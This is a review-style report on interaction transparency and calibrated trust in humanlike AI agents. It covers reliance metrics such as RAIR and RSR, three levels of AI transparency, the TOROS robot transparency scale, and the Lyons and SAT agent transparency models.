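# Interaction transparency and calibrated trust in humanlike AI agents

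## Trust, reliance and what it means for trust to be calibrated

Interaction transparency is the extent to which a person dealing with an AI system can understand what it is, what it is doing and why, and how far to rely on it. The issue arises with any automated system, from an autopilot to a spam filter, but it differs for humanlike agents, which resemble people in language, voice, body or manner. A chatbot such as ChatGPT answers typed questions in fluent prose. A voice assistant such as Amazon's Alexa has a name and answers aloud. A social robot such as Pepper, a child-sized machine built to greet customers in shops, also has a face, arms and gestures. People judge one another by fluency, voice and expression, and they readily attribute human traits to machines with these features, a tendency called anthropomorphism, even though the features don't show whether an answer is correct.

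Transparency is better judged by whether it leads to calibrated trust, which is trust that matches what the agent can do, than by whether it makes people trust the agent more. More trust is an improvement only where the agent deserves it. A person can trust a chatbot too much, by following its wrong advice about a medicine, or too little, by discarding its correct advice. The standard of calibrated trust comes from research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories, and it depends on distinctions that people tend to blur in everyday speech.

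### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of work on automation, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Much of this research shares that definition. Both conditions matter, because a user who could check every answer instantly and without effort would face no uncertainty and not need trust, and a user with nothing to lose from a wrong answer would not be vulnerable.

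Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting an answer or letting the system act. Lee and See place trust and reliance at different points in a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Often they don't, as when an operator trusts a machine but has no time to switch it on, or finds that doing so takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on something they don't trust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the case of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option available. According to *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), research on AI advice has also found that people sometimes accept a system's advice while keeping their reservations about the system.

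Trustworthiness consists of the properties of an agent that would justify trusting it. The standard account comes from management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, reduced a long list of proposed qualities to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence within a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable. Someone can have some of these qualities without the others. For example, a junior employee may hesitate to confess a mistake to a brilliant and honest mentor who has shown no sign of caring about that employee in particular.

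Mayer and colleagues define trust a little differently from Lee and See, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions whether or not one can monitor that party. Lee and See object that a willingness is already an intention, and that treating trust as an intention mixes its effects with those of workload or self-confidence. Both papers distinguish trust from acting on it, which matters more for this report than their disagreement.

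Applying this account to machines is awkward because Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition to parties who seem to act with a will of their own, and it is not obvious what benevolence would mean in software. Lee and See translate ability into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), integrity into process (whether its way of working suits the situation), and benevolence into purpose (what its designers built it to do). For a shopping chatbot, the question about benevolence becomes whether the retailer built it to find the customer a good product or to sell the one with the highest margin. That question has an answer, but the chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence of which purpose it was built for.

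In Mayer and colleagues' model, trust comes from the trustee's *perceived* ability, benevolence and integrity. These perceptions can be too high or too low, which is why trust can need calibrating.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Engineers faced the problem of people using automation badly before anyone wrote about calibrating trust in chatbots. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named the two main failures misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, which they commonly traced to false alarms. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers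 and lost much of their potential benefit.

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. Misuse often stems from over-trust, where trust exceeds what the system can do, and disuse often stems from under-trust, where trust falls short of it (Lee and See call this distrust).

Lee and See add two properties that describe how finely trust matches capability. Resolution is how sharply trust distinguishes levels of capability. If one system is nearly always right and another is right half the time, a user who trusts the better one only slightly more has trust with poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. Someone with high functional specificity may trust a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph but not to supply a legal citation. Someone with high temporal specificity adjusts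 their trust when circumstances change what the system can do, as when a voice assistant is used in a noisy kitchen.

Calibration alone is not enough, as an example shows. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, getting 95% of the 80 routine ones right and 50% of the 20 unusual ones. The user, working alone, gets 75% of each kind right.

A user who always relies on the assistant gets 76 routine questions and 10 unusual ones right, 86 in all. A user who never relies on it gets 75 right. A user who relies on it for the routine questions and answers the unusual ones without help gets 76 plus 15 right, or 91.

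Now suppose a user expects the assistant to be right 86% of the time on every kind of question. This user is perfectly calibrated on average, because under-trusting the assistant on routine questions cancels out over-trusting it on unusual ones. But since 86% is better than the user's own 75%, a user with this belief would sensibly rely on the assistant every time, which loses five correct answers.

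The assistant's average accuracy also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose the user moves to work in which half the questions are unusual. Although the assistant has not changed, always relying on it now yields 72.5 correct answers in 100, fewer than the user would get alone. A user who knew which kinds of questions the assistant answers well, and relied on it only for those, would get 85.

He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) define appropriate reliance as relying on a system where it is more accurate than the human and not relying on it where it is inaccurate. This standard is demanding because users must know something about their own accuracy as well as the machine's. The assistant's errors must also have some pattern. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if errors are random and nobody can detect them, the best policy is to follow whichever party does better on average. In the example,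 91 is reachable because the errors cluster in the unusual questions and the user can recognise an unusual question on sight.

Which answers the user accepts matters as well as how many. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between the loss caused by relying too much or too little overall and the loss caused by failing to tell cases apart. In the example, the ideal user relies on the assistant 80 times. A user who also relies on it 80 times, but picks the questions at random, can expect about 84 correct answers, fewer than if they always relied on it.

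### How researchers measure trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, so researchers mostly measure it by asking people about it. Schemmer and colleagues, for instance, had participants rate four statements on a seven-point scale. One was about reliable support, another was "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind", and the other two were more or less directly about whether the AI deserved trust. The answers were statistically consistent with one another, so the four items probably measure a single attitude. They cannot show whether that attitude is warranted, because none of them refers to how often the AI was right.

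In an open-ended survey, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about chatbots' plausible but false answers. About one in nine described adjusting their trust to the situation. One participant would believe the chatbot fully where a mistake was acceptable, but only 70–80% where the answer had to be right. Ryser and colleagues count this as calibration. It is a sensible way to decide when to check an answer, but the stakes of a question do not change the chatbot's accuracy. By Lee and See's definitions, trust should depend on what the chatbot can do, and the stakes should affect reliance instead.

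Researchers measure reliance by observing what people do, but the simplest measures are misleading. One is the agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the AI's. Suppose the 100 questions above are yes-or-no questions, and the user's mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's. On average, both will be right on 64.5 questions and both wrong on 3.5, so a user who never looks at the assistant's answers will still match them 68% of the time. For this reason, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does not infer reliance from cases where the person's first answer already matches the advice.

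The usual remedy is to have people answer first, show them the advice, and let them revise. Researchers can then calculate the switch fraction, which is the share of answers people change after seeing the advice. For numerical estimates, they can use the weight of advice, which measures how far people move from their first guess toward the advice. Someone who guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway, for a weight of 0.5. Both measures show how much the advice influenced people, but not whether it was good advice.

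Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios for measuring appropriate reliance. Both exclude every case in which the advice matches the person's first answer.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) starts from the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the correct answer:

RAIR = switches to correct advice ÷ all cases of a wrong first answer and correct advice

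Relative self-reliance (RSR) starts from the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person held firm:

RSR = rejections of wrong advice ÷ all cases of a correct first answer and wrong advice

A low RAIR indicates under-reliance and a low RSR indicates over-reliance. A user who could always tell whose answer was right would score 100% on both. In the example, only the assistant is right on an average of 21.5 questions, and only the user is right on an average of 10.5. The different ways of relying on the assistant give the following results.

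| How the user relies on the assistant | Correct answers in 100 | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 75 | 0% | 100% |
| On 80 questions picked at random | 83.8 | 80% | 20% |
| Always | 86 | 100% | 0% |
| On routine questions only | 91 | 88% | 71% |

In the first three rows the two ratios add up to 100%, because a user who cannot tell good advice from bad can only raise one ratio by lowering the other. Only the user who separates the two kinds of question does well on both. Even this user misses good advice on an average of 2.5 unusual questions, where the assistant was right and the user was wrong. To catch those, the user would have to judge individual answers, as well as know which kinds of question the assistant handles well.

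Researchers have not settled on these ratios. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Ten used RAIR and nine used RSR. Thirteen reported over-reliance separately, often using an older definition that counts any final acceptance of wrong advice. That older measure has the same flaw as the agreement fraction, since it includes errors the person would have made without the advice. In the example, a user who ignored the assistant completely would still match a quarter of its wrong answers.

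The two ratios require people to give a first answer without help, and having committed to an answer may make them slower to change it. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have reduced the switching they observed. Most people also use chatbots differently, tending to ask before they have a view. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that the whole approach fits conversation badly. A chatbot's reply may be partly right. Its influence builds up over many turns, through framing and wording as much as through any recommendation, and a question about a career or a relationship may have no correct answer to score against. They suggest tracking how much of the output people keep, whether they click through to sources, and whether they reached their goal, sometimes weeks later. These proposals are reasonable,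 but the results are much harder to reduce to a single score, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used the answer-first design.

### Why a higher trust score does not show better calibration

A trust score describes only the user, so it can't show whether their trust is calibrated to the agent without a measure of what the agent can do. A rise from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale improves calibration if the agent's ability warrants a 6, but worsens it if that ability warrants a 3. In practice, the evidence also gives little reason to expect trust scores to rise when people get better at using advice.

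Schemmer and colleagues ran an experiment in which 200 people each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw a classifier's verdict, and could then revise their answer. Half of them also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the classifier. The highlighting raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, while RSR barely changed (71.9% against 69.5%, well within chance). People who saw the highlighting took more of the good advice without clearly taking more of the bad. Their trust scores were nearly the same as those of the group without highlighting (4.40 against 4.45), so the questionnaire alone would not have shown that the explanations had any effect.

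In the same experiment, people who reported more trust followed the classifier's advice more, whether it was right or wrong. They were more likely to switch to correct advice and less likely to reject wrong advice.

The gain in RAIR is right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and the links with trust are statistically firmer but small. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, so following the advice may have raised their trust, rather than trust leading them to follow it. The researchers also chose the reviews so that half the advice was wrong, which is far worse than the classifier's usual 86% accuracy. These limitations don't make the trust score a good measure of calibration, but they do make the experiment a weak basis for estimating how large the gap between the two usually is.

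People's attitudes towards an AI system can be only loosely connected to their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance correlated moderately with how often people followed the system's recommendations (r = 0.425), which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report lower reliance, while those who made more use of the AI's explanations tended to report higher reliance. If careful users go back to the evidence, a designer who tries to maximise self-reported reliance could end up discouraging them from doing so.

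Behavioural measures of appropriate reliance can improve overall even when people get no better at telling good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding written explanations to an AI's advice improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations increased how often people followed the advice by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong, so there was no sign that anyone had become better at spotting errors. When advice is right more often than not, a general increase in following it raises the overall score.

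In the example of the 100 questions, a user who follows the assistant on a random half of them gets 80.5 right. Suppose something such as a warmer voice then raises the user's confidence in the assistant, and the user starts following it every time. Trust and reliance have both increased, and the number of correct answers rises to 86, although the user has learned nothing about when the assistant fails. If half the questions had been unusual, the same change would have left the user slightly worse off.

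## What interaction transparency is and how it differs from explaining the algorithm

Most writers on AI ethics favour transparency, but they mean very different things by it. In *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 sets of guidelines and found transparency in 73, more than any other principle. Some guidelines called for organisations to publish source code, while others called for them to disclose how they use data, what a system's limitations are or who is responsible for it. A customer asking a bank's chatbot about an overdraft fee could receive all of this information and still not know whether to believe the answer.

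### Three levels of transparency

Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, argued for a concept of transparency that covers more than the algorithm. Haresamudram, Larsson and Heintz (2023), in *Three Levels of AI Transparency*, divide this wider concept into algorithmic, interaction and social transparency. Algorithmic transparency is how far people can inspect or explain a model's inner workings. Interaction transparency concerns what a user can understand while interacting with the system. Social transparency is openness towards society about a system's effects, use and governance.

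Each level requires different people to disclose different things. In the bank's case, algorithmic transparency requires the developer to give an auditor enough access to check, for instance, whether the model treats some groups of customers worse than others. Interaction transparency requires the chatbot's designers to make clear to the customer that it is software, which questions it can handle and when to check its answers. Social transparency requires the bank to tell regulators and the public where it uses the system and who is responsible for the results. In a doctoral thesis on humanlike agents, *Interactions with Pseudo-Sapiens*, Haresamudram (2025) notes that algorithmic transparency is essential for an auditor but unlikely to be useful to a consumer. Haresamudram also argues that interaction transparency has had too little attention, while explainability research and the European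 debate on regulation have kept attention on the other two levels.

Haresamudram and two co-authors present the three levels as necessary for building trust in AI, which is a different aim from calibrating it. The difference matters because companies have their own reasons for wanting transparency. *Socially Responsible AI Algorithms* (2021) reports the researcher Adrian Weller's distinction between what different groups want from transparency. Developers want to understand how the algorithm works, users want to understand what the system is doing and why, and companies that release the system want consumers to feel safe and comfortable using it. A reassuring interface could achieve the company's aim while leaving users more confident in the system than they should be.

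### Explaining a model and explaining to a person

The field of explainable AI (XAI) develops methods for showing how a model reached its output. The highlighted words in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment are a typical example. Another is the counterfactual, which might show a loan applicant what change to the application would have reversed the decision. Haresamudram assigns to the algorithmic level such technical explanations, and to the interaction level the explanations consumers need to use a system. The two can overlap, since a method invented for engineers may also help customers, but that benefit has to be demonstrated.

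Technical explanations can mislead even specialists. *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists misused and overtrusted visual explanations and failed to notice when the models were malfunctioning.

In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) blame the field's neglect of the social and behavioural sciences, which have studied for decades how people explain things to one another. Miller (2017) surveyed that research in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* and identified four features of human explanation. A travel assistant that recommends the 9:40 train can illustrate them.

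Explanations are contrastive, so a traveller who asks "why the 9:40?" usually means "why the 9:40 rather than the 8:15?" It may be enough to answer that the 8:15 has a tight connection. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg point out that this is often easier than giving a full account, because the explainer only has to know what separates the two cases. Explanations are also selected. People pick one or two causes out of many, and a traveller doesn't expect to hear about the timetable database. Causes satisfy people more than probabilities do, so "most passengers take the 9:40" is a poor answer unless it includes the reason they take it. Explanations are also social, because they are part of an exchange between the person explaining and the person who wants to know.

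People find explanations with these features satisfying, but such explanations need not be true. A chatbot can give a contrastive, causal and well-chosen answer that is not faithful, meaning that it does not report what actually produced the recommendation. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) warn in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* that explanations from large language models can be convincing without accurately reflecting the model's internal reasoning. A company that selects one cause out of many can also choose a flattering one. For example, the assistant may mention the easier connection and leave out the commission.

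The preference for causes over probabilities also makes calibration harder. To decide how far to rely on the assistant, the traveller needs to know how often it is right about connections like this one. That rate doesn't explain why the assistant made a particular recommendation, so a good explanation of the recommendation can leave it out.

Explanations take time to read, and a driver approaching a junction doesn't have that time. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on people working alongside AI systems, treats the transparency of a system's display as separate from its explainability. It concludes that when people have enough time to review explanations, both may directly affect their decisions.

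### Disclosure and the form it takes

Disclosure means making information available. It is the part of transparency that laws can most easily require, but a company can disclose information without anyone understanding it. Felzmann, Fosch Villaronga and colleagues (2019) found that the transparency requirement in the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, focuses on providing information and explanations. They argue that the context in which people receive the information also matters.

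Larsson and colleagues use the term mediation for how an explanation or information reaches a person, including the words, symbols and images used. They stress that these choices are not neutral, since a word can draw attention to one feature of a system and away from another. For example, if a chatbot's settings page offers "memory", users may think of a friend who remembers them. Calling the same function "stored notes from your earlier chats" is more likely to make them wonder who else can read the notes.

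Cookie banners show that disclosure can fail to inform people. They are meant to tell people about data collection and obtain their consent, but Larsson and colleagues cite several studies in which most consumers did not understand such notices. Other studies they cite suggest that the amount of information overwhelms people until they ignore it.

The four facets in the chapter's title are mediation, explanation in the XAI sense, literacy and the legal trade-off. Literacy is the knowledge the audience brings. A user who has never heard that chatbots invent citations will read a warning about "hallucinations" differently from one who has been misled by an invented citation. But Larsson and colleagues are wary of policies that rely on literacy, because such policies can shift the work of scrutiny from companies to individual users.

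The legal facet concerns legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and personal data used in training, and stopping people from gaming the system. One proposal would give oversight bodies full access to a system and the public less. That would improve algorithmic transparency for the inspectors, but the bank's customer would notice no change in the chatbot.

The four facets apply at all three levels. An auditor's report, for example, also has to be written in some form for some reader. But mediation and literacy matter more for users at the interaction level than for auditors, because users usually have only the interface and a few seconds.

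### Seeing into a system and seeing through it

In an older sense of the word, a tool is transparent when its user stops noticing it. A skilled carpenter thinks about the nail rather than the hammer. Andrada, Clowes and Smart (2023), in *Varieties of Transparency*, call this transparency-in-use and contrast it with reflective transparency, the ability to see into a system and understand how it works or what it does to people.

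People can use a device smoothly without understanding how it works, and the reverse is also possible, as the philosopher Michael Wheeler has pointed out. An engineer may understand exactly how a broken device works and still be unable to use it smoothly, while a device that people use without a thought may be very hard to understand. Andrada and colleagues give the algorithm that ranked posts on Facebook as an example of easy use without understanding. People used it so easily that they hardly noticed it, and they had very little insight into why they saw one post and not another.

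The paper does not recommend choosing between the two kinds of transparency, and its main example is Google Maps. A driver in traffic needs directions that demand no thought, and an app that kept interrupting with explanations would be dangerous. The same person planning the journey at home may want to know why the app chose one route over another, and to change how it chooses. Transparency-in-use lets people simply act, while reflective transparency lets them step back and reconsider how they are using the technology.

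Chatbots and voice assistants achieve transparency-in-use unusually easily because their users already know how to converse. Someone who asks about an overdraft in ordinary sentences can think about the overdraft and forget the software. This is convenient, but it also means that users give little thought to the software's weaknesses when they decide whether to rely on it.

Haresamudram's account of interaction transparency draws on both senses. The thesis divides it into informational transparency, which is what an agent directly tells the user, and behavioural transparency, which comes from the agent's form and conduct. On this view, designers can make an agent more transparent by making it more humanlike, because people already know much about how humans behave. The thesis gives the example of a humanoid robot's arm, whose movements people can predict more intuitively than those of an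 industrial arm.

The example is convincing but limited. People can predict how the humanoid arm will move because it moves like a human arm. A chatbot's confident phrasing also resembles a person's, but the resemblance may not extend to how much the chatbot knows. Haresamudram recognises that humanlikeness can lead people to credit an agent with competence it lacks, with possibly grave consequences for safety, and that companies could exploit a false sense of transparency to manipulate users.

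The thesis's other example of the behavioural kind is a chatbot that offers buttons at each step, which is not a humanlike feature. The buttons show users what they can do next without describing the chatbot's abilities in words, whereas a blank text box gives no such guidance. Haresamudram offers this as an interpretation of one of the thesis's experiments, which did not test it directly, but it plausibly explains why buttons suit people who have a definite task to finish.

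### Whether transparency lies in the system, the message or the user

Robotics researchers have defined transparency in terms of the robot's behaviour, its messages or the user's understanding. *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2025) quotes one definition that describes transparency as "essentially the opposite of unpredictability", which would be a property of the robot's behaviour. A second equates it with the robot explaining its actions. A third defines it as the extent to which users understand the robot's ability, intent and constraints.

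Predictable behaviour, messages from the agent and user understanding are each insufficient to define interaction transparency. A cleaning robot that follows a timetable will still surprise a visitor who hasn't seen the timetable. A message may go unread. A user may understand an agent's faults only because a colleague explained them. Andrada and colleagues treat transparency as a relation between a technology and a user or group of users. This fits the definition of interaction transparency as how far a user *can* understand the system while interacting with it. The same banking chatbot may be transparent to a clerk who knows the bank's products and opaque to a new customer, so anyone who calls it transparent has to specify for whom.

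In a position paper, Mazzola and colleagues argue for "justified trust", meaning confidence in a machine whose actual capabilities meet people's expectations and which communicates enough for them to understand its behaviour. They argue that this trust depends on both transparency and "human awareness", the robot's ability to interpret what people are doing and what they need. A robot without human awareness will explain itself in ways that don't suit its listener, perhaps giving a child an explanation meant for a developer. A robot with social skills but little transparency can produce blind trust.

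Justified trust is a stricter standard than calibrated trust. Suppose a user trusts an assistant to be right 86% of the time because it has a pleasant voice, and it does happen to be right that often. This trust is calibrated on average, but only by luck, and it won't fall if an update makes the assistant less accurate without changing its voice. The paper reports no experiment, so it offers this standard without evidence that any particular design meets it.

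Angelopoulos and colleagues built a questionnaire, the Transparency Of RObots Scale (TOROS), to measure transparency from the user's side. Earlier studies had often relied on their own untested questions. The team began with 64 statements, divided equally among four expected aspects of transparency. Legibility was about what the robot is doing, explainability about why, and predictability about what it will do next. The fourth, "meta-understanding", was about whether people could form a mental model of how the robot works that they could use to predict its behavior.

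In the first experiment, 322 people saw a picture-based scenario in which a robot headed for its charging station. Eight versions varied whether its legibility, explainability and predictability were high or low. The researchers then used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike, and cut the list to 26. Three factors remained:

| Factor | Statements | Example |
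|---|---|---|
| Illegibility | 10 | "I am unsure what the robot does." |
| Explainability | 7 | "The robot provides clear explanations for its actions." |
| Predictability | 9 | "The robot's behavior is predictable." |

Meta-understanding did not remain a separate factor. Several of its statements were grouped under Illegibility, which suggests that people did not sharply distinguish what a robot is doing from how it works.

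In the second experiment, 901 people watched a video of the robot Pepper behaving with high or low transparency, and answered in English, German or Italian. The three-factor structure fitted the English and Italian answers well and the German answers less well. A single factor fitted poorly in every language, so the researchers recommend treating transparency as three scores and interpreting any overall average with caution. Average scores are also not strictly comparable across languages, because the language groups seem to use some statements differently.

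One of the paper's reviewers also worried that the Illegibility factor might reflect wording rather than a real dimension of transparency, because eight of its ten statements are negatively worded. The researchers tested a model that sorted the statements purely by wording, and it fitted poorly.

The scale is sensitive, since overall scores for the two videos differed by about two standard deviations, a very large effect. It is less clear what the scale measures. In the first experiment, changing how well the robot explained itself affected ratings of its predictability more than changing how predictable it was (partial eta squared, a measure of effect size, was 0.12 against 0.07). Explanations may have helped people foresee what the robot would do, or they may only have made people feel that they could. The experiments cannot distinguish these possibilities because they collected ratings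 and did not score anyone's predictions.

TOROS therefore measures perceived transparency, as Angelopoulos and colleagues note. Participants also trusted the robot's performance more after the high-transparency video, and the researchers treat this as support for the scale because they expected transparency to increase trust. They did not compare that trust with how well the robot could perform, so the result doesn't show whether the trust was calibrated. The participants also only watched the robot, and the researchers recommend further tests with people who interact with one directly.

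### Three test cases

Suppose a company offers health advice through "Nurse Clara", a chatbot with a photograph and an invented hospital career. The chatbot runs on an open-weight model, meaning that its developer has published the numerical parameters. Anyone can download and examine them, though researchers cannot yet explain everything they find. The patient, however, is mistaken about what Clara is. Algorithmic transparency is therefore fairly high, but interaction transparency is low. Removing the false biography would help the patient immediately, while publishing more about the model would not help.

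In the second case, nobody can explain how the model reaches its answers, but its interface shows accurate error rates. These rates are more useful when they are broken down by type of question. In the earlier example of 100 questions, a user who saw only the assistant's overall accuracy would still end up with 86 correct answers. With separate rates for routine and unusual questions, the user could reach 91 without knowing how the model works.

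So users can know how far to rely on a model even if it is uninterpretable. They still won't know why it gave a particular answer, which matters a great deal to someone who wants to contest a refused loan. The stated error rates also have to stay accurate, and a rate measured before an update may no longer apply after it. The National Academies observe that people will struggle to keep an accurate mental model of a system that keeps learning and changing.

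In the third case, a user feels well informed but predicts the agent badly. After reading the chatbot's friendly introduction, this user believes that the chatbot checks every statement against the web, when it searches only for some questions. The user would agree with a questionnaire statement such as "I feel informed", but interaction transparency is low by the definition, because a mistaken belief isn't understanding. The design is at fault if most users form the same mistaken belief from the introduction, but mostly not if nearly everyone else understood a clear notice that this user skipped.

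The way to find out whether users understand an agent is to have them predict what it will do next, or which of its answers will be wrong, and then score the predictions. A questionnaire is still worth giving alongside this test, because users who report high understanding but predict badly are at particular risk of over-trust. They see no reason to check the agent's answers.

### Whether the term gathers unlike things

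The definition covers what a system is, what it is doing, why it is doing it and how far to rely on it. A critic could object that these have little in common. One sentence can tell a customer that a chatbot is software, but describing its reliability takes statistics, and giving its reasons takes an explanation. The TOROS results partly support this objection, since a single factor fitted poorly even for questions about one robot's behaviour. The term has also been used in another sense. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) reports that Stuart and colleagues used "interaction transparency" in 2012 to mean that people's actions in their exchanges on a digital system can be observed. Such a loose term is open to abuse, since a company could put "I am an AI" at the top of a chat window and claim to have achieved interaction transparency.

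The best reason to group the parts together is that the same person needs them for the same decision. The bank's customer has to judge whether to act on an answer, usually at once and with only the conversation as evidence. An auditor has more time, more access and a different question to answer. The parts also depend on one another. A patient who believes that Clara is a nurse will expect the mistakes a nurse might make, and won't watch for an invented drug interaction.

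This justifies keeping the term as a name for a group of related questions, but not giving each agent a single transparency score. Anyone who claims that one agent is more transparent than another should say in which respect and for which users. Joseph Lyons's model of human-robot transparency and the models built on situation awareness partly address this by listing what an agent should convey. Ease of use should be left off the list, because a customer can chat easily with the bank's assistant and still be wrong about what it is, what it is doing and how often it makes mistakes.

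## What an agent should convey: models from research on operators and robots

Some of the most detailed lists of what an agent should convey come from military research. The typical user is an operator who supervises several unmanned vehicles that can change their own routes, and who must decide quickly whether to take control of one. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, reviewed this work for Australia's defence science agency and identified two models of transparency. Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force proposed the first, and a team at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the second, the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model.

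### Lyons's model

Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, argued that earlier studies had defined transparency too narrowly, either as explaining a robot's unexpected behaviour or as telling users how reliable a system was. Lyons's model has six parts, four about the robot and its situation and two about the person working with it.

The first part is purpose. Users should know why the robot was built and what broad principles govern how it treats people. For example, if a robot can override an order, its operator should know in advance when and why it might do so.

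The second part covers the task. Lyons gives the example of a search-and-rescue robot that flies to an emergency, looks for victims, checks them for signs of life, alerts the rescuers and returns to base. An operator who sees the robot hovering will leave it alone if it is checking for signs of life, but will suspect a fault if it is supposed to be flying home. This part also covers the robot's progress, its mistakes and its abilities in the current conditions. If its sensors detect signs of life less reliably in mountains, the operator may decide to send a human search party instead.

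The third part is analysis, or how the robot reaches its decisions. An operator who knows that the robot combines satellite images with ground sensor readings can take over navigation after learning that the ground sensors have been compromised. The fourth is the environment, including terrain, weather, threats and time limits. A robot that climbs to avoid hostile forces should report that its sensors work less well at the new height.

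The last two parts concern the person. Under teamwork, the robot should convey which tasks it is responsible for, which are the human's, and how much autonomy it currently has. It might gather and analyse information by itself but leave the decision to the operator. Under human state, it should convey what it has detected about the person's workload, emotions or fatigue, perhaps by offering to take on more work when the operator is overloaded. This is close to the "human awareness" that Mazzola and colleagues pair with transparency, but Lyons also wants the robot to tell the person what it has inferred, which lets the person correct it.

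Lyons does not expect a robot to convey all this during a mission. Training can teach operators about its purpose and methods, and displays can show what changes from minute to minute.

### The SAT model and its two-way extension

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) starts from Mica Endsley's theory of how people keep track of a changing situation. Endsley distinguishes three levels of awareness: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. For example, a fighter pilot may see three enemy aircraft flying close together, work out what the formation suggests about their objectives, and predict whether they will attack.

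The SAT model applies these levels to what an operator needs to know about an agent:

- Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions.
- Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, how likely its plan is to succeed and how uncertain these predictions are.

Suppose an agent recommends sending one vehicle to a target when another is closer. Chen and colleagues describe a map that uses larger icons for vehicles that can arrive sooner and more solid icons for those better equipped for the job. The operator can see at a glance that the closer vehicle lacks the right equipment, so the map shows the reason for the recommendation, which is level 2 information, without a written explanation.

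The model also draws on a framework for designing software agents around beliefs (the agent's information about the world), desires (its goals) and intentions (the goals it has committed to pursuing). Its remaining source is a proposal by John Lee (of Lee and See) that operators should be able to see a system's purpose, process and performance.

In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues allow an agent to skip levels. An operator with little time may need only the proposed action and its likely result. Their aim is calibrated trust, and they say they do not expect trust to rise with transparency.

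In the original model, information travels only from the agent to the operator. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) presents a two-way version, the Dynamic SAT model, which draws on Lyons for the division of labour. In this version, the human also conveys goals, reasoning and expectations to the agent, and each keeps the other informed about its share of the work. For example, an agent might report that its plan accounts for three constraints. An operator who has read an intelligence report that the agent hasn't seen could then tell it to ignore one of them. Without the agent's reasoning, the operator might never have noticed that an unimportant constraint was distorting the plan.

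The extended model is "dynamic" because plans, reasoning and predictions affect one another. If a self-driving vehicle gets stuck in mud, its prediction has failed and it needs a new goal, getting out, which changes its reasoning and its next prediction. An operator who hears about the new goal but still sees the old arrival time will be misinformed.

The SAT model has influential critics. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report for the nuclear industry, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) acknowledge that the model has dominated research on the subject, but they consider its conceptual foundations weak, its levels ambiguous, and any claim that it has been validated premature. They complain that designers have put the same kind of information at different levels. The ambiguity goes back to the original paper, which lists an agent's past performance under both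 level 2 and level 3. The displays that Bhaskara classes as "high transparency" also vary. Some added predicted outcomes, one added uncertainty, and another added only the time when the agent received a report. Two experiments that both seem to test "more transparency" may therefore test different information.

### What each model leaves out

Lyons sorts information by subject, while the SAT model sorts it by whether it helps the user understand what is happening, why, or what comes next. Much of the content is the same. Both include the agent's current task and its reasoning. Both also cover the environment, which Lyons treats separately and the SAT model includes among the constraints at level 2.

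The 2014 SAT model leaves out almost everything about the person, including the division of labour and the operator's stress and fatigue. The 2018 extension adds the division of labour, but it covers people's roles and reasoning much more than their emotions. Purpose in the SAT model is mostly the agent's current goal, whereas Lyons also includes why the agent exists and what principles it follows.

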